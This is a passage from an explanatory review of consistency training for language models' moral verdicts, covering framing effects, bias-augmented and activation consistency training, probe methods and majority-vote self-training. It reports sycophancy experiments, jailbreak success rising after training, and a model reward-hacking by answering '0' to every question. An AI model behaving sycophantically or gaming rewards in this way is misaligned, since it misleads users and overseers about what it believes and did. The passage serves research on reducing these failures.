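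The 5 to 15 points aren't a measure of inconsistency, because a change of wording can also change what is at stake. The clause about further crimes adds a benefit that the original hostage dilemma doesn't mention, so a model that becomes more willing to kill the leader may be responding sensibly to new information. An attempt to stress an outcome can easily add one in this way. Whether replacing strangers with family should change the verdict depends on whether people owe more to their own children than to others. Mentioning the screams comes closest to a pure change of framing, since a reader would already assume that the hostages were terrified, but a similar sentence would add a fact to a dilemma that gave no hint of suffering.

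Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Adding any sentence might therefore have caused some of the shift, although the small effects van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits suggest that this part is modest.

Sauter and Schirmer could raise or lower the sensitivity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activations on the original dilemmas and on the variants, then added or subtracted it while the model was answering. On 32 dilemmas left out of this calculation, subtracting enough of it removed the average shift toward breaking the rule, and scores on general tests fell by about 1 to 3 points. Using this method on the relational variants would make the model treat a user's family more like strangers. An impartial consequentialist would say this removed a framing effect,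 but many other people would call it over-invariance.

Sauter and Schirmer don't say which sensitivities a model should have. They suggest that a legal AI system might need to be less sensitive than a personal assistant, and they warn that training a model to be very robust could cause "contextual blindness", such as failing to distinguish a routine act from an urgent necessity.

### When the user asks for another moral outlook

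A user's own values raise a similar problem. In their discussion of sycophancy, Pres and colleagues want the answer to stay the same whatever the user seems to prefer. Elsewhere they describe models that give different answers to groups with different principles, provided users have declared those principles themselves. The sentence "In my faith, a promise of secrecy is absolute" may be a biasing cue if the user wants to know what the doctor ought to do, but the answer depends on it if she wants to know what her faith requires. Treating every such sentence as a cue in training will reward the model for ignoring requests to reason from a particular outlook.

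In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured how training that favours one outlook affects this ability. Their questions concerned cultural values in everyday decisions, such as whether to defer to a team leader or defend one's own view. They didn't study moral verdicts or consistency training. For each of six value dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They then asked new questions in three ways: with no instruction, with an instruction to answer from a stated side, and with a request to identify which answer expressed that side. In the last two, a model succeeded on a question only if it got both sides right.

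After three passes through the training data, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on nearly every new question when given no instruction. Dierking and colleagues call this "default collapse". The model could follow instructions to take either side on only 0.9 percent of questions, down from 88 percent, and could identify both sides on 11 percent, down from 76 percent. The results were almost the same on questions about work and family, two topics the researchers had left out of the training data.

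Those figures probably overstate what the model lost. A model that always picks the same answer scores zero on both tests, however much it knows about the other side. When Llama-3.1 was told to take the side it had been trained against and answered in its own words, its average rating fell only from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means it fully followed the instruction. Further training on the identification task alone raised identification to 94 percent and instruction-following to 95 percent, while the model still chose the trained side by default on 90 percent of questions. This suggests that the first round of training had made the other outlook harder to reach but had not erased it.

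But the two abilities didn't always decline together. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with political survey questions, instruction-following fell from 46 to 31 percent, while identification rose from 13 to 33 percent.

It is a conjecture that these results extend to consistency training on moral questions, and how plausible it is depends on which pairs of prompts are used. Pairs that state different outlooks but require the same verdict directly push the model to disregard the outlook. Pairs that differ only in option order or synonyms don't favour one side in the same way. Either way, a developer can check whether the trained model still gives a different answer when a user asks what a Kantian or a utilitarian would say.

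### Whether people agree more about questions than about answers

One objection to consistency training is that it only replaces one hard task with another, since developers must specify which pairs of prompts should get the same verdict instead of which verdicts are right. Pres and colleagues reply that the pairs are often easier to specify. In ethics, people who disagree about whether the doctor should warn the partner can still agree that the order of the options is irrelevant.

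This reply is convincing for a useful range of changes, some of which have large effects. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested often gave different verdicts when the instructions moved to the system prompt, and hardly anyone would defend those differences on moral grounds. A developer could try to remove them without taking a position on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Pres and colleagues' claim that people can agree more easily on which prompts are equivalent than on the answers is much weaker for disputed pairs. Anyone who thinks that the keeper may leave the gate open but may not open it will also deny that the two prompts are equivalent, so agreeing on equivalence is no easier than agreeing on the answers. Pres and colleagues argue for their claim but don't measure it. A survey could test it by asking the same people for their verdicts and which prompts they consider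 equivalent, then comparing how often they agree on each.

A cautious developer could train only on pairs that nobody disputes. The other pairs would score 0, and the model would face no direct pressure to answer them alike. But Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalise beyond the relations used in it, much as training on some instructions helps models follow others. If it does, a model that learns to ignore the difference between "begin" and "start" might also become less sensitive to whether someone opens a gate or leaves it open. The developer should therefore measure the gap on the disputed pairs before and after training. If the 60-point gap on the flood gate shrank to 10 points after training on synonyms alone, the model would have moved toward the consequentialist's position even though nobody had chosen that.

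## How models are trained to give the same answer

Once a developer has a list of prompts that should get the same verdict, they train the model on it using a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from what they want. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the loss for consistency training in a general form:

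loss = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is whatever should match between them, and d measures the difference. The formula doesn't include a right answer. In the doctor example, τ₁ and τ₂ could be the "warn" and "confidence" wordings, f could be the probability of yes, and d could be the squared gap, which starts at 0.16.

If d measures disagreement between sampled answers, training makes the model more certain as well as more consistent, even where the case is close. Pres and colleagues' score gives −1 for each such disagreement, so its average for the doctor model is minus the flip rate, or −0.56. If both wordings moved to a probability of 0.60, the score would improve only to −0.48, because of the noise floor. Only a model that always answers yes or always answers no can score perfectly. A loss that compares probabilities,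 by contrast, is already zero when both are 0.60.

Under either kind of loss, a model could also do perfectly by answering yes to every question. Pres and colleagues therefore combine the consistency loss with an ordinary one:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × inconsistency

The number λ sets how much agreement counts compared with everything else the developer wants. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes what happened when researchers trained a model that answers questions about medical images without the ordinary loss. At first they penalised only the differences between its answers to paraphrases, expecting it to settle on the correct ones. Instead, it learned to give the same answer to every question. They fixed this by adding an accuracy loss with equal weight.

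A loss for accuracy requires right answers, which a developer may not have for moral questions. Pres and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't require them: penalising the model for moving away from the original model's answers. This would discourage the model from answering yes to everything, but would also tend to preserve the original model's mistakes.

### One fixed answer for many wordings

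The simplest method, paraphrase augmentation, trains the model on several wordings of a question, all paired with one answer that the developer chose in advance. The loss for each wording is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the chosen answer. If the developer chooses "yes" for the doctor question, the loss is 0.22 on the "warn" wording (−ln 0.80) and 0.92 on the "confidence" wording (−ln 0.40). The total loss reaches zero only when both probabilities are 1, so training makes the model's answers consistent by bringing the probability of the chosen answer close to 1 under every wording.

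Africa and Mani's definition excludes this method because the method needs labelled answers, but those labels can come from another model. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) found that GPT-4 was the most consistent of the models tested on paraphrased questions. The researchers collected its answers to paraphrases from several question sets and used them to train two smaller Llama models further, a process called fine-tuning. A developer who did the same with moral questions would give the smaller models GPT-4's verdicts as well as its consistency.

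In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) examined how training a model on several wordings at once affects its weights. Each wording calls for a slightly different adjustment to each weight. For 57 percent of the weights, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their total size. The cancellation is better evidence than the 57 percent that the wordings interfere with one another, because some disagreement is likely by chance when there are several wordings and many weights barely matter.

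For each weight, Sadrieh's method finds the dominant direction of adjustment across the wordings and averages only the adjustments in that direction. One version first discards the smallest adjustments, and another discards some at random. When training could change all of a model's weights, the method nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary paraphrase augmentation gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce that variation.

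The same experiments suggest why a developer can't solve the problem by finding one good wording. Wordings were rarely good or bad for every question. On average, 54 percent of the variation came from how the wording combined with the question. Sadrieh used standard language tasks, but if the same is true of moral questions, a wording that makes a model too permissive about medical secrets might make it too strict about a daughter's diary.

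### Penalising differences between answers

A penalty method also takes several wordings as input, but its loss compares the model's answers with each other. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes-or-no answer with probabilities p and q under the two wordings, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This penalty is zero when p and q are equal and grows roughly with the square of the gap. It is 0.33 for the doctor model's 0.80 and 0.40, but only 0.026 for 0.80 and 0.70, so training concentrates on large framing effects. Training brings the probabilities closer together, but the penalty itself does not require them to be near 0 or 1.

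KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) usually differ, so some researchers add the two, and others use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of both. A developer can also apply a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two answers as fixed so that the gradient flows only through the other. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stop-gradient in a loss that adds a weighted divergence to the ordinary task loss. Its printed formula fixes the answer to the altered prompt and moves the answer to the original prompt toward it, although the paper's explanation treats the original as the reference. Anyone who reuses the formula on moral questions should check which answer is fixed, because that determines whether 0.80 moves toward 0.40 or 0.40 moves toward 0.80.

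When answers are long, the penalty can be small even if the verdicts differ. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a penalty usually averages the divergence over all the tokens. Suppose two 200-word replies about the doctor are identical except that one contains the word "not". The replies give opposite verdicts, but the average is taken mostly over words on which they agree. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes its own per-token penalty as a practical substitute and leaves open whether lowering it makes the final answers agree.

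Penalties can also work without labels. One older method pulls the answers to all wordings toward their average. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers found this lowers overall performance, perhaps because weak answers distort the average. Hejabi and colleagues use the majority answer instead. If the most probable answer is yes under three of five wordings, yes becomes the label for all five. A second term pulls hesitant or dissenting answers toward the average of the most confident majority answers. Training skips any question without a strict majority, so it would skip the doctor example, where one wording favours yes and the other no.

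Hejabi and colleagues tried this on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 prompt formats each. Agreement rose by an average of 11.6 percent, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 percent. With the averaging method, agreement fell by 0.4 percent. The rise in accuracy makes sense if a model's correct answers tend to recur across wordings while its mistakes vary. Hejabi and colleagues start from this assumption, which they base on tasks with known answers.

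Evidence is mixed on whether the gains extend beyond the training data. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement improved in 64 of 80 combinations. Sadrieh tested a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and found that it made answers consistent only on material similar to the training data. A model trained with this penalty on dilemmas about medical confidentiality might therefore still give inconsistent answers about a quarrel between flatmates.

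### Copying the answer from a clean prompt

Sometimes a developer knows which of two prompts contains a biasing cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call the prompt with the cue "wrapped" and the same prompt without it "clean". A clean prompt might ask whether the doctor should warn the partner, and the wrapped prompt might add, "I think she should keep quiet."

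Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It trains a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as if the cue were absent. The developer collects the model's own answers to clean prompts, without having to decide whether they are right, then fine-tunes the model to give each answer to the wrapped version of its prompt. The loss is again −ln p, where p is now the probability of the clean answer given the wrapped prompt.

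If the doctor model says yes with probability 0.80 on the clean prompt and 0.40 on the wrapped one, about 80 of every 100 training answers will be yes and 20 will be no. For a probability q of yes on the wrapped prompt, the average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q is 0.80, so BCT copies the model's uncertainty as well as its usual answer. Even perfect training would leave the flip rate at the 32 percent noise floor. If the developer collected the clean answers at temperature zero, all 100 would be yes, and training would push q toward 1.

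Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long outdated, using 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Half the answers included step-by-step reasoning. In the wrapped prompts, the user suggested an answer. The researchers picked these suggestions at random, because if they had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposed. The researchers also mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model would keep its general abilities.

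For most biases, the measure was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. On new question sets, BCT lowered this figure from 23 to 3 percentage points when the bias was an answer suggested by the user. For eight biases absent from the training, it lowered the average from 43 to 27 points. A control model trained on unbiased prompts and its own answers to them averaged 38 points on the same eight biases, so some of the improvement came from extra fine-tuning of any kind.

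Chua and colleagues wrote the user's suggestion in 64 slightly different ways. When they used only one version, the reduction in the other biases fell from 37 to 20 percent. A developer who always writes "I think she should keep quiet" may likewise teach a model to ignore little more than that sentence.

BCT didn't help with option order. Swapping two options changed the model's answer in 51 percent of cases before training and 49 percent after BCT, against 48 percent for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that a reordered prompt contains no added text for the model to learn to ignore. The same is true of many moral rewordings. Neither "warn the partner" nor "break the patient's confidence" is a clean prompt with something added, so a developer using BCT on them must pick one as the anchor and train the model to give that wording's answer to both.

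### Learning from the model's own wrapped answers

BCT trains the model on the answer it should give to the wrapped prompt but doesn't use the answer it currently gives. Irpan and colleagues also tested a variant that uses both, based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example pairs a wrapped prompt with two answers: the model's answer to the clean prompt, marked as preferred, and its answer to the wrapped prompt, marked as rejected. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model.

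DPO can overshoot. The doctor model's clean and wrapped answers disagree with yes preferred in 48 percent of all pairs and with no preferred in 8 percent, a ratio of six to one. A setting called β controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. In an idealised case with only these two possible answers, the standard DPO formula would raise the wrapped probability of yes to exactly 0.80 with β = 1, and almost to 1 with β = 0.1, a common choice.

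In on-policy training, the model generates the very text that it then learns from. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of the same model, a student and a frozen teacher. The student writes an answer to the wrapped prompt. The teacher receives the clean prompt and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been there. For each token, the loss uses

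ln(student's probability on the wrapped prompt) − ln(teacher's probability on the clean prompt)

Suppose the student answers the doctor question with a single word. If it writes "yes", the difference is ln(0.40/0.80), or −0.69, and training makes "yes" more probable. If it writes "no", the difference is ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10, and training makes "no" less probable. These adjustments have no net effect once the student's probability of "yes" reaches 0.80, which is also the target in BCT.

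The two methods differ more on long answers. BCT trains on a fixed set of texts that the model wrote in response to clean prompts. Given a wrapped prompt, the model might begin its answer with "Loyalty to a patient comes first", which appears in none of those texts, and BCT would have given it no practice in continuing from there. In on-policy training, the student trains on answers it writes itself, including their openings, and gets a correction at every token.

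Han and colleagues compared BCT with on-policy training on three models, using exam questions in which a user promoted a wrong answer. The untrained models chose that answer 15.4 percent of the time on average. The rate fell to 11.2 percent with BCT and 8.1 percent with on-policy training. Some of the remaining cases are ordinary errors, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer when the user hasn't suggested it. When those errors are subtracted, on-policy training removed 76 to 85 percent of the effect of the user's suggestion, and BCT removed 36 to 72 percent.

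On-policy training also reduced general performance less. One model, gpt-oss-20b, lost between 15 and 35 percentage points on three general tests after BCT, but no more than about 7 after on-policy training. Han and colleagues think BCT leads models to memorise the surface of the training examples. The results fit that explanation but don't isolate memorisation as the cause. On-policy training takes more computing time because both copies must run at every step. Like BCT, it also depends on the model behaving well when it sees the clean prompt.

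### Matching the model's internal activations

All these methods compare text or its probability. Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations before it answers. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. The running total passed from one layer to the next is called the residual stream.

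Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean prompt, then overwrote its activations on the wrapped prompt with the recorded ones, a technique called patching. They patched only the prompt and let the model write its answer normally. Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent with patching at layer 20 alone and 86 percent with patching at every layer. Irpan and colleagues attributed the remaining 14 percent to ordinary factual errors or to the model using the suggestion after the patching had stopped.

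A developer can't patch real conversations, because nobody knows in advance what the clean version of a user's message would be. ACT therefore trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its input is a clean and a wrapped prompt, with no answers at all. Its loss is

average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the list of activations in the model during training, h₀ is the list in the original model, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences. The average runs over all layers and over the token positions that the two prompts share. The original activations stay fixed, so the wrapped prompt has to move toward the clean one. The output is a model that processes the shared part of the wrapped prompt much as the original model processed it without the cue.

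When Irpan and colleagues applied the loss at every token position, training became unstable, so they restricted it to the longest stretch of text that ends both prompts. If the wrapped prompt is "I think she should keep quiet. Should the doctor warn the partner?", the loss covers the whole question, but it covers almost nothing if the user's opinion comes after the question.

This restriction matters for reworded moral questions. "Should the doctor warn the partner?" and "Should the doctor break the patient's confidence?" share only the question mark at the end. ACT might still have some effect, since the model has processed the whole question by the last token, and Irpan and colleagues saw benefits even when the added text came at the end. But they tested only added cues, not rewordings of the question itself.

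*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces two variants that match other quantities inside the model. Each layer contains an attention component, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP variant compares the activations inside the MLP on the clean and wrapped prompts. Its loss is one minus their cosine similarity, so it depends on their direction but not their size. The attention variant compares the weights that each token assigns to earlier tokens, and its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights. Both variants apply only to text that the two prompts share, and the resulting model processes that text in nearly the same way with or without the cue.

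### What the tests on sycophancy found

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Chua and colleagues' question sets, and tested the models on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides BCT, ACT and DPO, they tried ordinary fine-tuning on "stale" answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier study.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is the percentage of unaltered MMLU questions it answered correctly. Each number has a margin of error of about one point.

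| Model | Untrained | Stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
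| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT improved resistance by 10 to 13 points on the Gemma models without reducing their accuracy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, by far the strongest of the five models, BCT added only about 3 points, and ACT's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A model that already resists most suggestions has less to learn from its own clean answers. DPO gave the best resistance on the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more sycophantic, and Irpan and colleagues don't establish why.

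The stale answers cut Gemini's MMLU score by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that a model should learn from answers it has just produced, since copying an older model can pass on its weaknesses. Fresh clean answers have a second advantage for moral questions, because they will reflect any changes a developer makes to the guidelines that shape the model's verdicts, while a stored set would train the model to return to its old verdicts.

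ACT and BCT have similar scores on sycophancy, but they seem to change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B. If the methods were equivalent, lowering one loss should lower the other. Instead, BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. BCT was also much better at stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse.

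Gautam and colleagues found the same division with more methods. ACT and the MLP and attention variants reduced one another's losses, while BCT mostly reduced only its own. In Gemma 3 4B, the three methods that work on the model's internals shifted the average activations in similar directions. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in the attention and MLP components, and in the deeper layers it pointed partly the opposite way. A model trained with BCT can thus give the same answer to both prompts while its internal processing of them differs more than before, so activation distance can be a misleading test of consistency.

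Gautam and colleagues' new variants did substantially better than BCT on sycophancy across five models, but BCT did better on other problems. For example, when a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, BCT kept Gemma 3 27B from producing text that resembled distress, while all three internal methods made such text more common. Gautam and colleagues suggest that matching how the model processes a prompt helps when a cue in the prompt causes the problem, and that training on whole answers is better when the problem develops over a reply or conversation.

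Training on one kind of consistency also affected behaviour that the researchers hadn't targeted. After BCT taught Gemma 3 27B to stay calm under repeated rejection, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49 to 87 percent. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when it should refuse. Similarly, training a model to keep its moral verdict when a user repeatedly objects to its advice could teach it to do so even when one of the objections is good.

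### Applying these methods to moral verdicts

Most of these experiments used questions with a known right answer. In the sycophancy tests, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that resisted it had done well. MMLU accuracy showed that the models hadn't become consistent by giving the same answer to everything. On a moral question, a tester can measure that a user's opinion moved the model from 0.80 to 0.40 but often can't tell whether that brought it closer to the right verdict. Unlike most of these experiments, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested moral verdicts after training.

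A developer could partly replace the right answers with other tests. They could use moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun, to detect a model that has begun to answer yes to everything. They could use contrast pairs to detect over-invariance, which Irpan and colleagues recognise as a risk of their own methods. Irpan and colleagues found little harm to the abilities they measured, but say their tests were not exhaustive and that a model might learn to ignore too much.

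The assumption that the clean answer, the one given to the plainly worded prompt, deserves to be copied is harder to replace. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had refused when asked plainly, so that they wouldn't train it to be consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can indeed amplify an existing flaw, in their case sycophancy. A developer who filtered moral questions in the same way would have to judge which clean verdicts were good enough to keep, and so would still be choosing verdicts. Without a filter, training would copy the bad clean verdicts to the wrapped prompts along with the good ones.

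Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect BCT to be easier than ACT to use in production because it doesn't require access to a model's activations. They recommend BCT but don't say that Google trained any released model this way. Their experiments covered exam questions and unsafe requests, so a company that used their method as described would not be training for consistent moral verdicts.

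## Which verdict the training fixes

A consistency loss measures only whether a model's answers to equivalent prompts match. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions in five wordings each and penalises the squared differences between the answers to those wordings. A model incurs no penalty on a question if it answers yes to all five wordings or no to all five. Choosing yes or no separately for each question gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts, all with a loss of zero. If each question has a right answer, the set that gets every question right has the same loss as the set that gets every question wrong.

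The verdicts needn't have anything to do with morality. If the paraphrases don't change people's names, a model could approve of an act whenever the agent's name begins with a vowel and still have zero loss. So something other than the loss determines which verdicts the model learns. In the doctor example, choices that look like technical details are enough to determine whether the model advises her to speak.

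### One disagreement settled three ways

The doctor model answers yes with probability p = 0.80 under the "warn" wording and q = 0.40 under the "confidence" wording. If the loss is (p − q)² and training can move both probabilities, each small step lowers p and raises q by the same amount. Their sum stays at 1.20, so they meet at 0.60. A developer can instead hold one probability fixed as the anchor, and the other then moves all the way to it.

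The last two columns of the table give the percentage of wrong answers on each assumption about what the doctor ought to do.

| Anchor | Probability of yes after training | Usual verdict | Loss | Wrong if she ought to warn | Wrong if she ought to keep silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both move equally | 0.60 | Warn | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| "Warn the partner" | 0.80 | Warn | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| "Break the patient's confidence" | 0.40 | Keep silent | 0 | 60 | 40 |

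In every row, the wording no longer affects the probability of yes, so all three models count as perfectly consistent. Yet the model anchored on the "confidence" wording usually advises silence, while the other two usually advise a warning. Without an anchor, training removes the whole framing effect but leaves the error rates at 40 and 60 percent, the same as the untrained model's averages.

The figure of 0.60 assumes that training adjusts the probabilities directly, whereas real training adjusts the model's weights. If each step followed the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two answers would meet at about 0.64, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near one half further than one near 1.

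A reward for matching sampled answers also pushes the model toward certainty. In the simplest case, the model ends up always giving the verdict that had the higher average probability across the wordings. The doctor model's average is 0.60, so both probabilities would move to 1. If the "confidence" wording had started at 0.10, the average would have been 0.45, and both would have moved to 0.

The average also depends on how many paraphrases of each kind the training set contains. Suppose a developer adds three wordings that mention secrets or betrayal, and the model answers yes to each with probability 0.40. The average over all five wordings is now 0.48, so the usual verdict changes from warning to silence, although the developer has added no facts or arguments. A developer who asks a language model for paraphrases may not notice how many lean each way.

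Choosing an anchor avoids this dependence on numbers but requires a reason to prefer one wording. A developer can leave out a user's opinion because it has no bearing on what the doctor ought to do, but has no similar reason to prefer either wording of the doctor's choice. "Warn the partner" draws attention to what the partner gains, and "break the patient's confidence" to what the patient loses. The developer could look for a plainer wording, such as "tell the partner about the infection", and use the model's answer to it for every wording. If the developer treats that wording as neutral and the model answers yes with probability 0.55, 0.55 becomes the verdict everywhere, even though the loss gives no evidence that it is better than 0.80 or 0.40.

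A developer can at least test how much the choice of anchor wording matters by training a separate copy of the model with each wording as the anchor. The choice did little harm on questions where all the copies give the same verdict, but on the rest the developer has chosen a verdict by choosing an anchor, perhaps without meaning to.

### A consistency test for truth that arbitrary rules pass

Researchers ran into the same problem when they used consistency to find out what a language model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, without giving the probe any right answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the probe sees the activations for the question followed by "Yes" and for the question followed by "No".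 If it assigns these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a probe that gives neither answer a high probability. The hope was that few things a model represents, other than truth, would satisfy both conditions.

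Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both terms of the loss. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 to some questions and 0 to the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The second term excludes the probe that always hedges, but every possible h still gets a perfect score. A further theorem shows that for any probe, even an imperfect one, there is another with the same loss that classifies the questions in whatever way one likes.

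These proofs show only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did well on the ordinary prompts. Then the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Of 50 probes trained from different random starting values but otherwise identical, a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

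In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned model showed a similar pattern, but the result was clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. The probes consistently predicted Alice's opinion, much as a sycophantic model can consistently agree with its user.

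Farquhar and colleagues also found that small changes to the prompt affected which property the probes picked up, with no principled reason to prefer any one prompt. A developer choosing between the "warn" and "confidence" wordings likewise has no principled reason to prefer either.

The CCS experiments are only an analogy for what consistency training would do to moral verdicts. CCS trains a separate probe and doesn't change the model's answers, it compares a claim with its negation rather than two wordings of one question, and the models tested are old. The theorem carries over more directly because it depends on the form of the loss, not on the model. Adding a term that excludes one unwanted solution, such as always hedging, doesn't make the remaining solutions any more likely to be right.

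### Learning from the model's own majority

Another line of work, mostly in mathematics, trains models on agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt. The model answers a problem many times, and the training program uses the most common answer as the label, so nobody has to supply the right one. The program rewards the attempts that gave that answer, then repeats the process with the updated model.

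Like Hejabi and colleagues' majority method, this relies on mistakes being more scattered than right answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 percent of its attempts and otherwise gives one of twenty wrong numbers, each 3 percent of the time, so the right answer easily wins the vote. A yes-or-no moral question has only one wrong answer, so mistakes can't scatter. If a model gives the right verdict 40 percent of the time, it gives the wrong one 60 percent of the time, and the wrong one will usually win.

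According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's initially most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once a wrong answer has the majority, attempts that give it are rewarded and correct attempts are not. The wrong answer then becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. The same paper found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

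*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start. As training went on, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer approached 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero. This is an extreme case, because the model was far too weak for the problems. But *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also moved toward agreement faster when trained on majority labels than on correct ones, using problems from the 2024 competition.

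The agreed answer can even be unrelated to the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained this way on science problems. In its written reasoning, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and derived a correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave "0" as its final answer to both problems. All its other attempts also ended in "0", so it earned the full reward.

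Collapse isn't inevitable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that majority training can improve a model at first and make it collapse later. It also describes safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when such rewards can replace checking against right answers, and says it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

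Majority training could also make a framing effect worse. If the doctor model's votes were counted separately for each wording, the probability for the "warn" wording would move from 0.80 to 1 and the probability for the "confidence" wording from 0.40 to 0. Repeated runs of either prompt would always agree, reducing the noise floor to zero, but the gap between the wordings would grow from 40 points to 100. Pooling equal numbers of votes from both wordings would move both probabilities to 1. These results are calculated from the proposition, not measured in an experiment, but they show why a developer who reports higher consistency must say whether answers agree across runs or across wordings.

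The mathematics researchers noticed the collapse because they had the right answers and could see accuracy fall. A developer who trained on contested moral questions would see agreement rise toward 100 percent but would have no measure of accuracy to compare it with.

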